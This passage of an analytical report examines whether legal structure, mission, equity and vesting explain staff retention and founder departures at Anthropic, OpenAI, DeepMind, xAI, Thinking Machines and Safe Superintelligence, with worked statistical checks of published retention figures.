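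SignalFire's 64 percent retention figure for Meta covers the whole company, including the people who sell advertising, rather than its AI staff alone, because those staff have no separate company page on LinkedIn. LinkedIn profiles also do not give reasons for departures, so the figure counts the thousands of people Meta laid off in late 2022 and 2023 in the same way as people who resigned.

How much weight the gaps can bear depends on the number of hires, which SignalFire did not publish. Suppose that it followed 150 people at Anthropic and 600 at DeepMind. Then 120 of the Anthropic hires stayed, and if three more had left, its rate would have equalled DeepMind's. Even if staff at both labs were equally likely to stay, chance would often produce a larger gap than this. The margin of error on the difference, at the usual 95 percent level, is

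1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 150 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 600) ≈ 0.07

or about seven percentage points. To tell 80 percent from 78 percent with the same confidence, SignalFire would have needed about 3,200 hires at each lab, more than three times Anthropic's whole staff at the end of 2024. The two-point lead over DeepMind is therefore no evidence that Anthropic retained people better.

Anthropic's 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. If the figures covered 150 hires at Anthropic and 400 at OpenAI, the margin of error would be about eight points, so the gap would probably be real. Anthropic's early staff seem to have stayed longer than OpenAI's, but the retention figures do not show why.

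### Moves between the labs

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. It did not give the number of moves, and an eight-to-one ratio is much weaker evidence if it comes from nine moves than if it comes from 90.

The size of each company also matters if SignalFire simply counted moves. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and each engineer was equally likely to switch to the other lab, four would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI, even if nobody preferred Anthropic. SignalFire thought part of the imbalance was unsurprising, since Anthropic was the hot new start-up and DeepMind had a larger team of longer-serving people. Longer-serving employees have usually vested more of their original equity, so they have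 less to lose by leaving.

Even so, moves between labs are better evidence of preference than retention rates are, because a person who moves has compared two employers. The people who left OpenAI for Anthropic included Jan Leike, who had publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities. But many others could have made the same move for a better product or a faster-rising share price.

Newer data give less reason to think that staff left DeepMind out of concern for safety. The British company Zeki Data found that 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 21 percent to Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Meta attracted almost as many as Anthropic without a comparable safety mission. The five current and former DeepMind employees Nolan interviewed about the departures mentioned cash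 offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

### DeepMind without a benefit corporation charter

DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. It has no benefit corporation charter of its own and no independent trust electing its directors, yet its two-year retention was nearly the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI had a controlling nonprofit and a Charter that took priority over investors' returns, but its retention was closer to Meta's. If legal protection for a mission were what kept people at a lab, OpenAI should have retained a larger share of its staff than DeepMind.

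Mission could still explain the difference in retention, since DeepMind arguably had one too. Many of its staff joined to do open-ended science, while OpenAI's staff had seen their board lose a fight with the chief executive. People may stay when they trust a lab to keep to its purpose, whatever its legal form. Three labs are too few to establish this, because one can always find a mission that staff believed in at the labs that kept them and a betrayal at the lab that did not.

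DeepMind has also reportedly held some researchers to noncompete clauses, which barred them from joining a rival for six to 12 months after they resigned while DeepMind continued to pay their salaries. Such a clause makes an outside offer less attractive, since the rival has to wait and the researcher spends months away from a fast-moving field. It may also inflate the retention figure. A researcher who resigns after 18 months and then serves six months of paid leave may still list DeepMind as her employer on her second anniversary, in which case SignalFire would count her as retained.

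Researchers in Europe also had few alternatives. According to Zeki's data, DeepMind made 49 percent of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23. Its share fell to 18.6 percent by 2025–26 as Anthropic, the French company Mistral and others expanded there. Over roughly the same period, DeepMind's worldwide ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to one to about two to one. Its legal form did not change, so other causes must explain the decline.

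### Other reasons to stay at Anthropic

The most obvious alternative to the mission as an explanation for Anthropic's higher retention is its rising share price. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in September 2023 and $61.5 billion in March 2025, the valuation at which it bought back staff shares that May, according to The Decoder. Someone who joined in early 2023 therefore reached her second anniversary with half of her original grant unvested and the company worth many times more than when she arrived. OpenAI's staff also had valuable unvested shares, so the share price explains Anthropic's lead only if its staff had more to lose by leaving, relative to their other offers, than OpenAI's did. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was true without data on individual grants.

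A two-year retention rate is also measured when employees' equity is most likely to keep them, after the shares have had time to rise but before most grants have vested. Aldatmaz and colleagues found that option grants elsewhere only delayed departures. If equity did the same for Anthropic's early hires, SignalFire's two-year figure would not include the later departures.

Some engineers may have wanted to work on the best product. Claude was popular with software developers, the same people Anthropic was trying to hire. Shamos expected this advantage to be temporary and predicted that OpenAI would become the favourite again once it released GPT-5. OpenAI released it in August 2025, but Anthropic was still far ahead in Zeki's figures for the whole year. This suggests there was no quick reversal, though Claude's continued popularity could explain part of Anthropic's lead.

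SignalFire also mentioned flexible work, autonomy for researchers and career paths that did not force people into management, all of which can appeal to people who don't care about AI risk. Like Burbano's freelancers, Anthropic's staff may also value the company's mission partly as a sign that it is a decent employer. If so, they might stay after it weakened a safety promise, as long as it kept treating them well.

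In July 2025, SignalFire published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* with Anthropic's head of recruiting for sales and related roles. The article claims that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. Its evidence is the recruiter's account of the company, not a staff survey or a comparison with other labs. It also gives offer acceptance rates of 88 percent for technical roles and 95 percent for sales and related roles. If belief in AI safety were the main reason to accept, one would expect researchers and engineers to have the higher acceptance rate, unless they also had better offers elsewhere. They probably did, so it is again hard to separate the effect of the mission from that of the job market.

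### Why hiring ratios mostly reflect growth

In August 2025 SignalFire published a different measure, the number of engineers a company hired over a year for each one who left. Mint gave the results as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google, and wrote of Anthropic's "retention advantage". But the ratio depends on growth as much as on retention:

hires per leaver = 1 + growth rate / leaving rate

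Suppose two companies each lose 10 percent of their engineers in a year, and one grows by 100 percent while the other grows by 5 percent, with both rates measured against headcount at the start of the year. Their ratios of hires to departures are 11 and 1.5, even though their engineers are equally likely to leave.

Differences in growth alone could produce SignalFire's whole ranking. SignalFire (2026) puts annual attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9 percent. If all four companies had lost engineers at that rate, the published ratios would require growth of about 15 percent at Anthropic, 11 percent at OpenAI, 10 percent at Meta and 1.5 percent at Google. SignalFire acknowledged that nobody should expect Meta and Google to grow as fast as young companies.

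The ratio also rises and falls with the hiring market. In the first half of 2021, financial technology start-ups hired 4.2 people for each one who left (Walker, 2025, *Startup Hiring vs Departures by Industry in H1 2021 and 2025*), well above Anthropic's ratio in 2025. By early 2025, start-ups in many industries were losing more people than they hired.

Zeki's figures for 2025 cover researchers and advanced engineers, not engineers in general, and differ greatly from SignalFire's.

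| Company | Two-year retention, all staff (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per leaver (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google | 78% (DeepMind only) | 1.17 | no 2025 figure reported |

The two ratios for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight, which the difference in job titles can hardly explain. SignalFire's ratio also fits badly with its own retention rate. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022. Even if the engineering staff had only doubled in the year SignalFire examined, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that about 60 engineers left for every 100 at the start. SignalFire's retention rate of 80 percent over two years implies that only about one person in ten leaves each year. The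 ratio is therefore a bad guide to how many engineers resigned, perhaps because SignalFire counted the end of internships and short contracts as departures, or because its data on recent moves are poor.

Zeki's numbers are better evidence for Anthropic. Dividing Anthropic's growth of 152 percent by 21 (its ratio of 22 minus one) gives about seven leavers a year for every 100 staff at the start. The same calculation for OpenAI, with growth of 97 percent and a ratio of 5.7, gives about 21 leavers. If Anthropic had lost people at OpenAI's rate while growing at its own, its ratio would have been about eight, not 22, so growth explains only a small part of its lead over OpenAI. The calculation is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. A company that has just hired most of its staff also has many people who have not yet passed the one-year cliff.

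### What the figures leave out about safety staff

None of these figures is specific to safety-focused staff. SignalFire's retention rates cover all employees, including recruiters, lawyers and accountants. Zeki follows 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, and Nolan reports its findings for fields such as language models, computer vision and robotics, but not for safety. Zeki, like SignalFire, relies on public information, and many people who work on safety have the same job titles as people who do not.

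A company-wide retention rate is compatible with almost any rate for a small group within the company. Suppose 15 of Anthropic's 150 early hires worked on safety. If all 15 stayed, the company would reach 80 percent with 105 of the other 135. If only seven stayed, it would reach 80 percent with 113 of the others. Nobody outside the company would notice whether the rate for the others was 78 percent, as in the first case, or 84 percent, as in the second.

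Meta is an example of how a company can expand its engineering staff quickly while losing most of the people behind its best-known work. It hired about two engineers for each one it lost, and Semafor concluded from SignalFire's data that it had the best record of the large technology companies. Yet its 2023 paper on Llama, its family of AI models, listed 14 authors, and only three of them still worked at Meta in August 2025.

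SignalFire's later report *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) leaves the newer AI labs out of its ranking of how long engineers stay because they "don't yet have long-term retention data". The firm's 2026 report includes no new retention rate for any single lab. In 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, was still using the 2025 rates to call Anthropic's retention the highest of all AI labs.

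Outsiders could track safety researchers as others tracked the Llama authors, by taking the names on each lab's safety papers from a given year and checking where those people worked two and four years later. This would miss people who don't publish and people who move to other work within the lab. It would still be closer to a retention rate for safety staff than anything SignalFire or Zeki has published, and it would not require access to the labs' personnel records.

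## Thinking Machines, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Google DeepMind compared

A legal duty to a public purpose is not enough to keep people at an AI lab, since some labs with such a duty have lost most of their founders within two years. Thinking Machines Lab, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Google DeepMind allow a rough comparison, because their legal forms differ and all four have lost prominent people since 2024.

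### The legal forms

Mira Murati set up Thinking Machines as a public benefit corporation, according to eWeek. At its launch in February 2025, the company wanted to build AI systems that "work with people collaboratively", as quoted in Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025). That purpose is more about how people use AI than about preventing a catastrophe.

Elon Musk's xAI was formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to the state's online business register (SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023)). Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* reported that it was a for-profit benefit corporation. Nevada's rules looked stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report, whereas Delaware requires only a report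 to shareholders every two years.

xAI was a public benefit corporation for about 14 months. State records show that it gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was fighting OpenAI in court, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen this form. Someone applying to xAI in early 2025 could easily have believed that the company still had a legal duty to the public.

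Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is harder to classify. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they called safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map", according to Fortune (2024). Their statement gives a purpose but not a legal form, so SSI is not evidence for or against benefit corporation status, though it is a good example of a company with a strong mission.

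DeepMind's founders tried to get a legal form of this kind and failed. Google had bought the lab in 2014 for $600 million, and the two sides negotiated over its autonomy for two years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*. DeepMind's leaders proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They reportedly argued that no single company should control such powerful technology, and Google objected that it had already spent too much on the lab. Alphabet, Google's parent, ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Because these executives answer to Google, they are badly placed to stop something it wants.

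### Four co-founders leave Thinking Machines

Andrew Tulloch turned down Meta's largest reported offer in the summer of 2025 but joined the company later that year. His initial refusal therefore does not prove that money could not recruit people like him.

The next exits came on 14 January 2026, when Murati told an all-hands meeting that she had dismissed Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, an early researcher, resigned by Slack message during the meeting, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. OpenAI announced shortly afterwards that it had hired all three. Two more researchers left the next day, and four of the five went to OpenAI.

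Reports differ on why Murati dismissed Zoph. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told her staff that she did not share Murati's concerns, and that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving. She also said the hiring had been under way for several weeks. If so, the dismissal probably affected when he left more than whether he did.

*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes an unnamed former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines staff, who said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering people "insane packages to return". The researcher was describing other people's motives and gave no figures. The researcher also mentioned frustration, since eased, over Thinking Machines' unclear product plans, and suspected that Simo wanted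 to disrupt the company's fundraising. That suspicion might explain why OpenAI paid so much, but not why the researchers accepted.

The people who left may also have given up valuable equity. Under the standard one-year cliff, anyone who joined at the February 2025 launch and left in January 2026 would have kept no shares. If so, either OpenAI's packages more than made up for the loss, or those who left did not expect their shares to be worth much. Their vesting terms are not public, and founders often negotiate their own.

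In July 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to announce leaving Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. The Decoder had counted six co-founders, so two remained. Weng said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) describes months of severe physical illness. A benefit corporation charter could not have helped with her illness. Days later, The Information reported that she would work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

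Thinking Machines released its first AI model for broad use (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*), and Weng left about two weeks later. By November a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) attributes the loss of engineers to much higher offers from competitors. Both Russian articles are second-hand.

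Even so, the venture firm Accel was preparing to lead a $5 billion funding round in November at a valuation of $40 billion, more than three times the previous one. If the round closes at that price, the remaining staff will have much more to lose by leaving. If fewer people then leave, that would be evidence that equity helps retain staff, since the company's legal form would not have changed.

### Founders leave xAI and Safe Superintelligence

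All 11 co-founders Musk recruited to xAI had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in mid-2024, Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, and Igor Babuschkin left that August to start a venture capital firm. Fortune (2026) reports that Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, announced their exits within a day of each other in February 2026. Manuel Kroiss, who ran pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and Ross Nordeen, a close aide to Musk, were the last to leave.

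Few of the departing xAI co-founders gave a reason that reveals much about the company. Ba thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team, and Curry (2026) notes in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* that Wu was also positive about his time there. But people who still own shares and expect to work with the same investors have good reason to leave politely. Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations (quoted in Fortune, 2026), so he may not have wanted all of his co-founders to stay.

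The acquisition and rebuilding of xAI explain the timing of most of its co-founders' departures much better than its decision to give up benefit corporation status. At first sight, xAI is the best evidence that legal form matters, because at most one co-founder left during its 14 months as a benefit corporation and at least ten left in the 22 months afterward. But seven of the 11 left between 9 February and 27 March 2026, about 21 months after the change, just as SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was absorbing xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Founders upset by the change could have waited for more shares to vest, but that is unlikely to explain why seven left in the same seven weeks.

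Gross, SSI's chief executive, left on 29 June 2025 to lead Meta's AI products division, according to Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* (2025). Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors* reports that SSI had earlier rejected Meta's bid to buy the whole company. Meta also acquired a stake in Gross's venture capital business, so his pay alone would not show what the move was worth to him. In his farewell he predicted that "miracles" would follow at SSI, according to CTech's *I expect miracles*. Sutskever wrote only that Gross's time there had been "winding down". Neither explained why Gross, despite his optimism about the company, left a year after founding it.

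### DeepMind's changed identity

DeepMind lost some of its best-known researchers in 2026. David Silver, who led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, went to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed him. In August Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab to become its chairman.

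Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the lab's purpose had changed. Google had reorganised it around improving and selling Gemini, leaving less room for open-ended science. A former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was then asked to build products for Google. In 2025 DeepMind also introduced a stricter internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, though it said it remained committed to publishing.

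Both changes take away freedoms for which the biologists in Stern's survey had accepted lower pay. The Financial Times also reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors within a year. Even if DeepMind matched rivals' pay in 2022, the same pay might no longer have been enough to keep staff in 2026.

Tom Hurd, founder of Zeki Data, linked DeepMind's worsening ratio of hires to leavers to the publication rules. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also growing extremely fast in those years and offering shares that might soon be worth far more. Nolan gives the ratio for only two quarters, the second of 2023 and the third of 2026, so readers cannot tell whether it began to fall before the new rules.

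The heavy losses Zeki reported from the AlphaFold team are also less dramatic than they first appear. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left, but the paper came out in 2021, so 55 percent were still there after five years. This means about 11 percent of those remaining left each year, only slightly above the 9 percent that SignalFire estimates for engineers at large technology companies.

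Zeki also reported a "net loss" in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, because 19.2 percent of leavers specialised in them but only 15.6 percent of joiners did. The two groups differ in size, so these shares alone don't show a net loss. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left over the whole year, then for every 100 leavers it lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31. It would have had a net loss only if it hired fewer than 1.23 people per leaver. DeepMind's research and engineering staff have grown by about 27 percent a year since 2022. There is good evidence that DeepMind's purpose changed, but weaker evidence that the change drove out an unusual number of people.

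### What else differed between the labs

| Lab | Legal form | How soon shares could become cash | Products | Whether the work matched what people had joined for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Public benefit corporation | Probably years | One tool by January 2026; first model in July | Some staff were unsure where the company was going |
| xAI | Benefit corporation until May 2024 | Sooner after SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | The chatbot Grok | Unclear from public statements |
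| Safe Superintelligence | Not publicly established | Probably years | None by August 2026 | No reported change of purpose |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | As soon as they vest | Gemini | Less than before, for those who came for open-ended science |

Thinking Machines and SSI could promise founding staff equity that might one day be worth billions. But Kahn and Goldman point out that few young labs can match the cash that Meta, Google or OpenAI pay, and that shares in young labs are riskier. Google and Meta have also given AI researchers stock that vests fast enough to sell within months. Axios adds that some researchers expect AI to automate much of their work, which would end their bargaining power. Researchers who expect this have a strong reason to prefer $5 million now to a chance of $50 million in eight years.

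Attitudes to such risk should depend on wealth. Suppose a researcher can have $8 million in shares she can sell, or start-up shares that have a one-in-four chance of being worth $40 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. The start-up shares are worth $10 million on average. Under logarithmic utility, their value to her depends on what she already owns:

- with $1 million, the safe shares add ln 9, or about 2.2, and the risky ones add a quarter of ln 41, or about 0.93;
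- with $50 million, the safe shares add ln(58 / 50), or about 0.148, and the risky ones add a quarter of ln(90 / 50), or about 0.147.

The first researcher should take the safe shares, while the second can choose whichever job she finds more interesting. This fits with young labs losing people to established ones, and with DeepMind veterans leaving to start companies after many years of Google pay. It also fits Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie's finding that going public leads a company's high-wage employees to leave for start-ups.

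Retention doesn't neatly track product success either. Thinking Machines had released only a tool for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a narrower task, when it lost Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. All three joined the part of OpenAI that builds products, so they may have wanted to see their work in use. But the company kept losing people after it released a model. SSI had nothing to sell and lost one co-founder, who was not part of its technical team. One of the complaints at DeepMind was about the effort to make Gemini succeed. A successful product probably helps a lab keep engineers who want users, though it may drive away scientists who don't.

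The clearest evidence of a mismatch between the work and what people had joined for comes from DeepMind, where staff who knew the lab before and after the change described it in their own words. No comparable testimony has come from xAI. At Thinking Machines, the complaint was that the company lacked direction, not that it had betrayed its promise of collaborative AI. Weng's reported new job, helping AI systems improve their successors, is very different from what the company had promised, but she said she left because of her health.

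DeepMind's failed bid for independence suggests that legal form could affect retention indirectly. If Google had been unable to direct DeepMind, the lab might have kept more of its researchers on open-ended science, and they might then have had less reason to leave. But DeepMind would still have needed enormous computing power, and Google would have been the obvious supplier. OpenAI became a product company even though a nonprofit controlled it.

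### What four labs can and cannot establish

Benefit corporation status is not enough to keep people. Thinking Machines had that status throughout and still lost four of its six co-founders in about ten months. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that the status always works, so no control group is needed. SSI, whose legal form is not known, shows that having a mission is not enough either, although it lost only one founder.

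These cases cannot show whether the status helps a lab keep its staff. Thinking Machines reportedly lost a third of its team, but without its charter it might have lost half, or the same third. Measuring the effect would require a similar lab that faced the same offers without the status, and none exists.

Four labs are too few for a reliable comparison, even with more careful measurement. Suppose two had the status throughout, two never had it, and the two with it kept the most staff. There are six ways to pick two labs out of four, so chance alone would produce this result one time in six. Researchers usually want that probability to be one in 20 or less before they take a result seriously. The actual cases are less clear-cut, since xAI changed its status and SSI's is unknown.

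The choice of cases may also understate how much legal form helps retain staff. These labs are well known partly because famous people left them, and a small benefit corporation that kept everyone would attract little attention.

Most of the people who left worked on training models, building products, predicting protein structures or running companies, not on safety. Ba led safety, but he also led research, and he mentioned no disagreement about either in his farewell. A public purpose should matter most to employees who joined because of it, and nothing suggests that most of these leavers did. Even a reliable finding that benefit corporation status made no difference to them would therefore be weak evidence about a safety researcher who chose her lab because of its promises.

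## OpenAI as a public benefit corporation: faster vesting and dissolved safety teams

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, after more than six years as a capped-profit company. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents the new structure partly as a way to "attract and retain the talent" that its mission requires. Within two months the company also made its stock vest sooner, and by the following August several of its best-known safety staff had left.

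### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI first proposed taking control away from the nonprofit and making it a large shareholder. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a company with no profit cap. But after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

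The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and investors and current and former staff held the other 47 percent. The foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which give it sole power to appoint directors. Holders of two thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the board in any year, but the foundation chooses the replacements. Anthropic's trust has less power because investors can abolish it and it elects only a majority of the directors.

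Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation forbids this on safety and security, where directors "must solely consider the Mission". In principle, if a researcher shows that a model is unsafe, directors should not weigh that finding against the billions the model would earn. But they could still decide that releasing a risky model serves the mission better than letting a less careful rival take the lead.

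The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. At first, every other foundation director sat on both boards, but OpenAI had a year to move one of them to the foundation's board alone.

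The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds outside supervision that most public benefit corporations lack. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year and make senior staff available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's stated mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense.

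Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's list of conditions gives an employee the right to take a concern to the committee or to an attorney general. The notice requirement also does not cover the OpenAI Charter of 2018, although both states expected the company to follow the Charter's principles. Six months later, OpenAI published new principles that omitted the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival.

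The effect of these rules depends on whether the foundation uses them. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but within days it yielded to pressure and reinstated him.

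The foundation now has more to lose from a confrontation. Previously, it would have received whatever remained after investors and staff had reached their caps, but now its stake rises and falls with the stock. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation's stake would fall by $13 billion. That is more than half of the $25 billion that *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) says the foundation will spend on health research and on making society more resilient to AI. Directors who care about those causes could sincerely believe that a delay would harm the public.

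Staff can also still leave and continue the work elsewhere. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which makes OpenAI less dependent on it than in 2023. But Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Staff who moved to Microsoft, as they threatened to in 2023, would probably be able to use those methods there.

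### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter doubt that the restructuring fixed what went wrong in 2023. They call OpenAI's nonprofit directors "mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees with equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the mission.

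Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also intervene too much, and badly. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors harmed the parent company and ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. At OpenAI, the directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned, and researchers who cared about safety later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the same thing could happen again, because directors who choose their own successors still control OpenAI.

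The argument about investors is strong, because investors nearly lost everything and still cannot remove the foundation's board. The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is weaker. It assumes that the researchers would have stayed if the board had done nothing, but Jan Leike's complaints about computing power and priorities when he left could have driven him out even if the board had left Altman in place. Fried and Reiter also count Mira Murati among the most safety-minded people to leave, though she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. They accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety. They study only three companies, so they cannot say how often guardians fail.

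Fried thinks a stock market listing could put the 2025 agreement at risk. He told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it. He expects no drama from the current directors, whom he describes as Altman's choices. However, Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, is still on the board. Gioino's article includes no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic.

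The California agreement partly answers Fried's concern, because it ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI would have to persuade the attorney general, an elected official, to give up powers he had publicly claimed as a success. However, the foundation keeps control only while it holds its Class N shares, and the agreement lets the foundation's own board decide whether to give them up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice. The attorney general could then go to court, but the agreement gives him no express veto. A researcher who joined because of the foundation's control would therefore be relying on its directors to keep that control through a stock market listing, even though the listing might be worth more if they gave it up.

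### Ordinary stock and an earlier first vesting date

The restructuring converted OpenAI employees' capped profit units into the same ordinary stock that everyone else held, with no limit on returns. Employees could now compare their shares directly with a rival's and would find them easier to sell after a public listing.

The shares also rose quickly. The foundation's stake implies that the company was worth $500 billion in October 2025. The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the existing shares had risen 46 percent, from $500 billion to $730 billion. An employee with $2 million in unvested stock at the restructuring would have forfeited about $2.9 million by leaving in April.

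OpenAI ended its one-year vesting cliff in December 2025, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). The change made it easier for new staff to leave early. Jacobs describes the dropped rule as a six-month minimum, so OpenAI may already have shortened the cliff once. The table shows how the cliff affects someone with a $4 million grant that vests in equal monthly parts over four years, assuming the share price stays the same.

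| Time of leaving | Kept with a one-year cliff | Kept with a six-month cliff | Kept with no cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 9 months | $0 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 12 months | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

After nine months, an employee with a one-year cliff would have to give up the full $4 million to take another job. Without the cliff, she would give up $3.25 million, so a rival could hire her for $750,000 less. The schedules are identical after the first anniversary, so the change makes no difference to anyone who stays that long.

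Ending the cliff makes an offer more attractive without adding shares. A candidate who sees a one-in-five chance that she will want to leave after nine months would expect to lose $150,000 to a one-year cliff, while a candidate who is certain to stay would expect to lose nothing. OpenAI's change therefore appeals most to people who might leave early, including researchers who want to see for themselves whether the company takes safety seriously and people who plan to move on as soon as another employer pays more.

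Walker thinks OpenAI now considers missing out on a good researcher a bigger risk than having one leave with a lot of money after six months. He notes that OpenAI's equity is much easier to sell than an ordinary start-up's, which makes the first months of vesting worth more. He reports that pay for AI engineers rose by more than 30 percent in a year, while the average pay package for new start-up staff was half what it had been in 2022. He doubts that most start-ups will copy the change, because few face the same competition.

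The difference could be large for a researcher who discovers a problem early. Suppose that after four months she learns that her team has skipped tests before a release. With a one-year cliff, she could resign with nothing or wait eight months for $1 million, and many people would convince themselves to wait. With no cliff, she could leave with $333,000, and each month of waiting would bring only another $83,000.

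She could also object more safely while still at the company. If her managers dismissed her in the eleventh month for being difficult, she would lose all the shares she had earned under a one-year cliff. Without the cliff, she would keep more than $800,000 worth. OpenAI promised in 2024 not to cancel vested equity, so she could also expect to keep those shares if she later criticised the company, though she would still be bound by confidentiality.

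Barret Zoph's career shows how quickly people now move. Fortune (2026) reports that he returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in early 2026 and left again five months later. Under the schedule in the table, he would have kept about a tenth of a new grant, but under either vesting cliff he would have kept none. His actual terms are not public, and he worked on enterprise sales, not safety.

### The safety teams and the people who left

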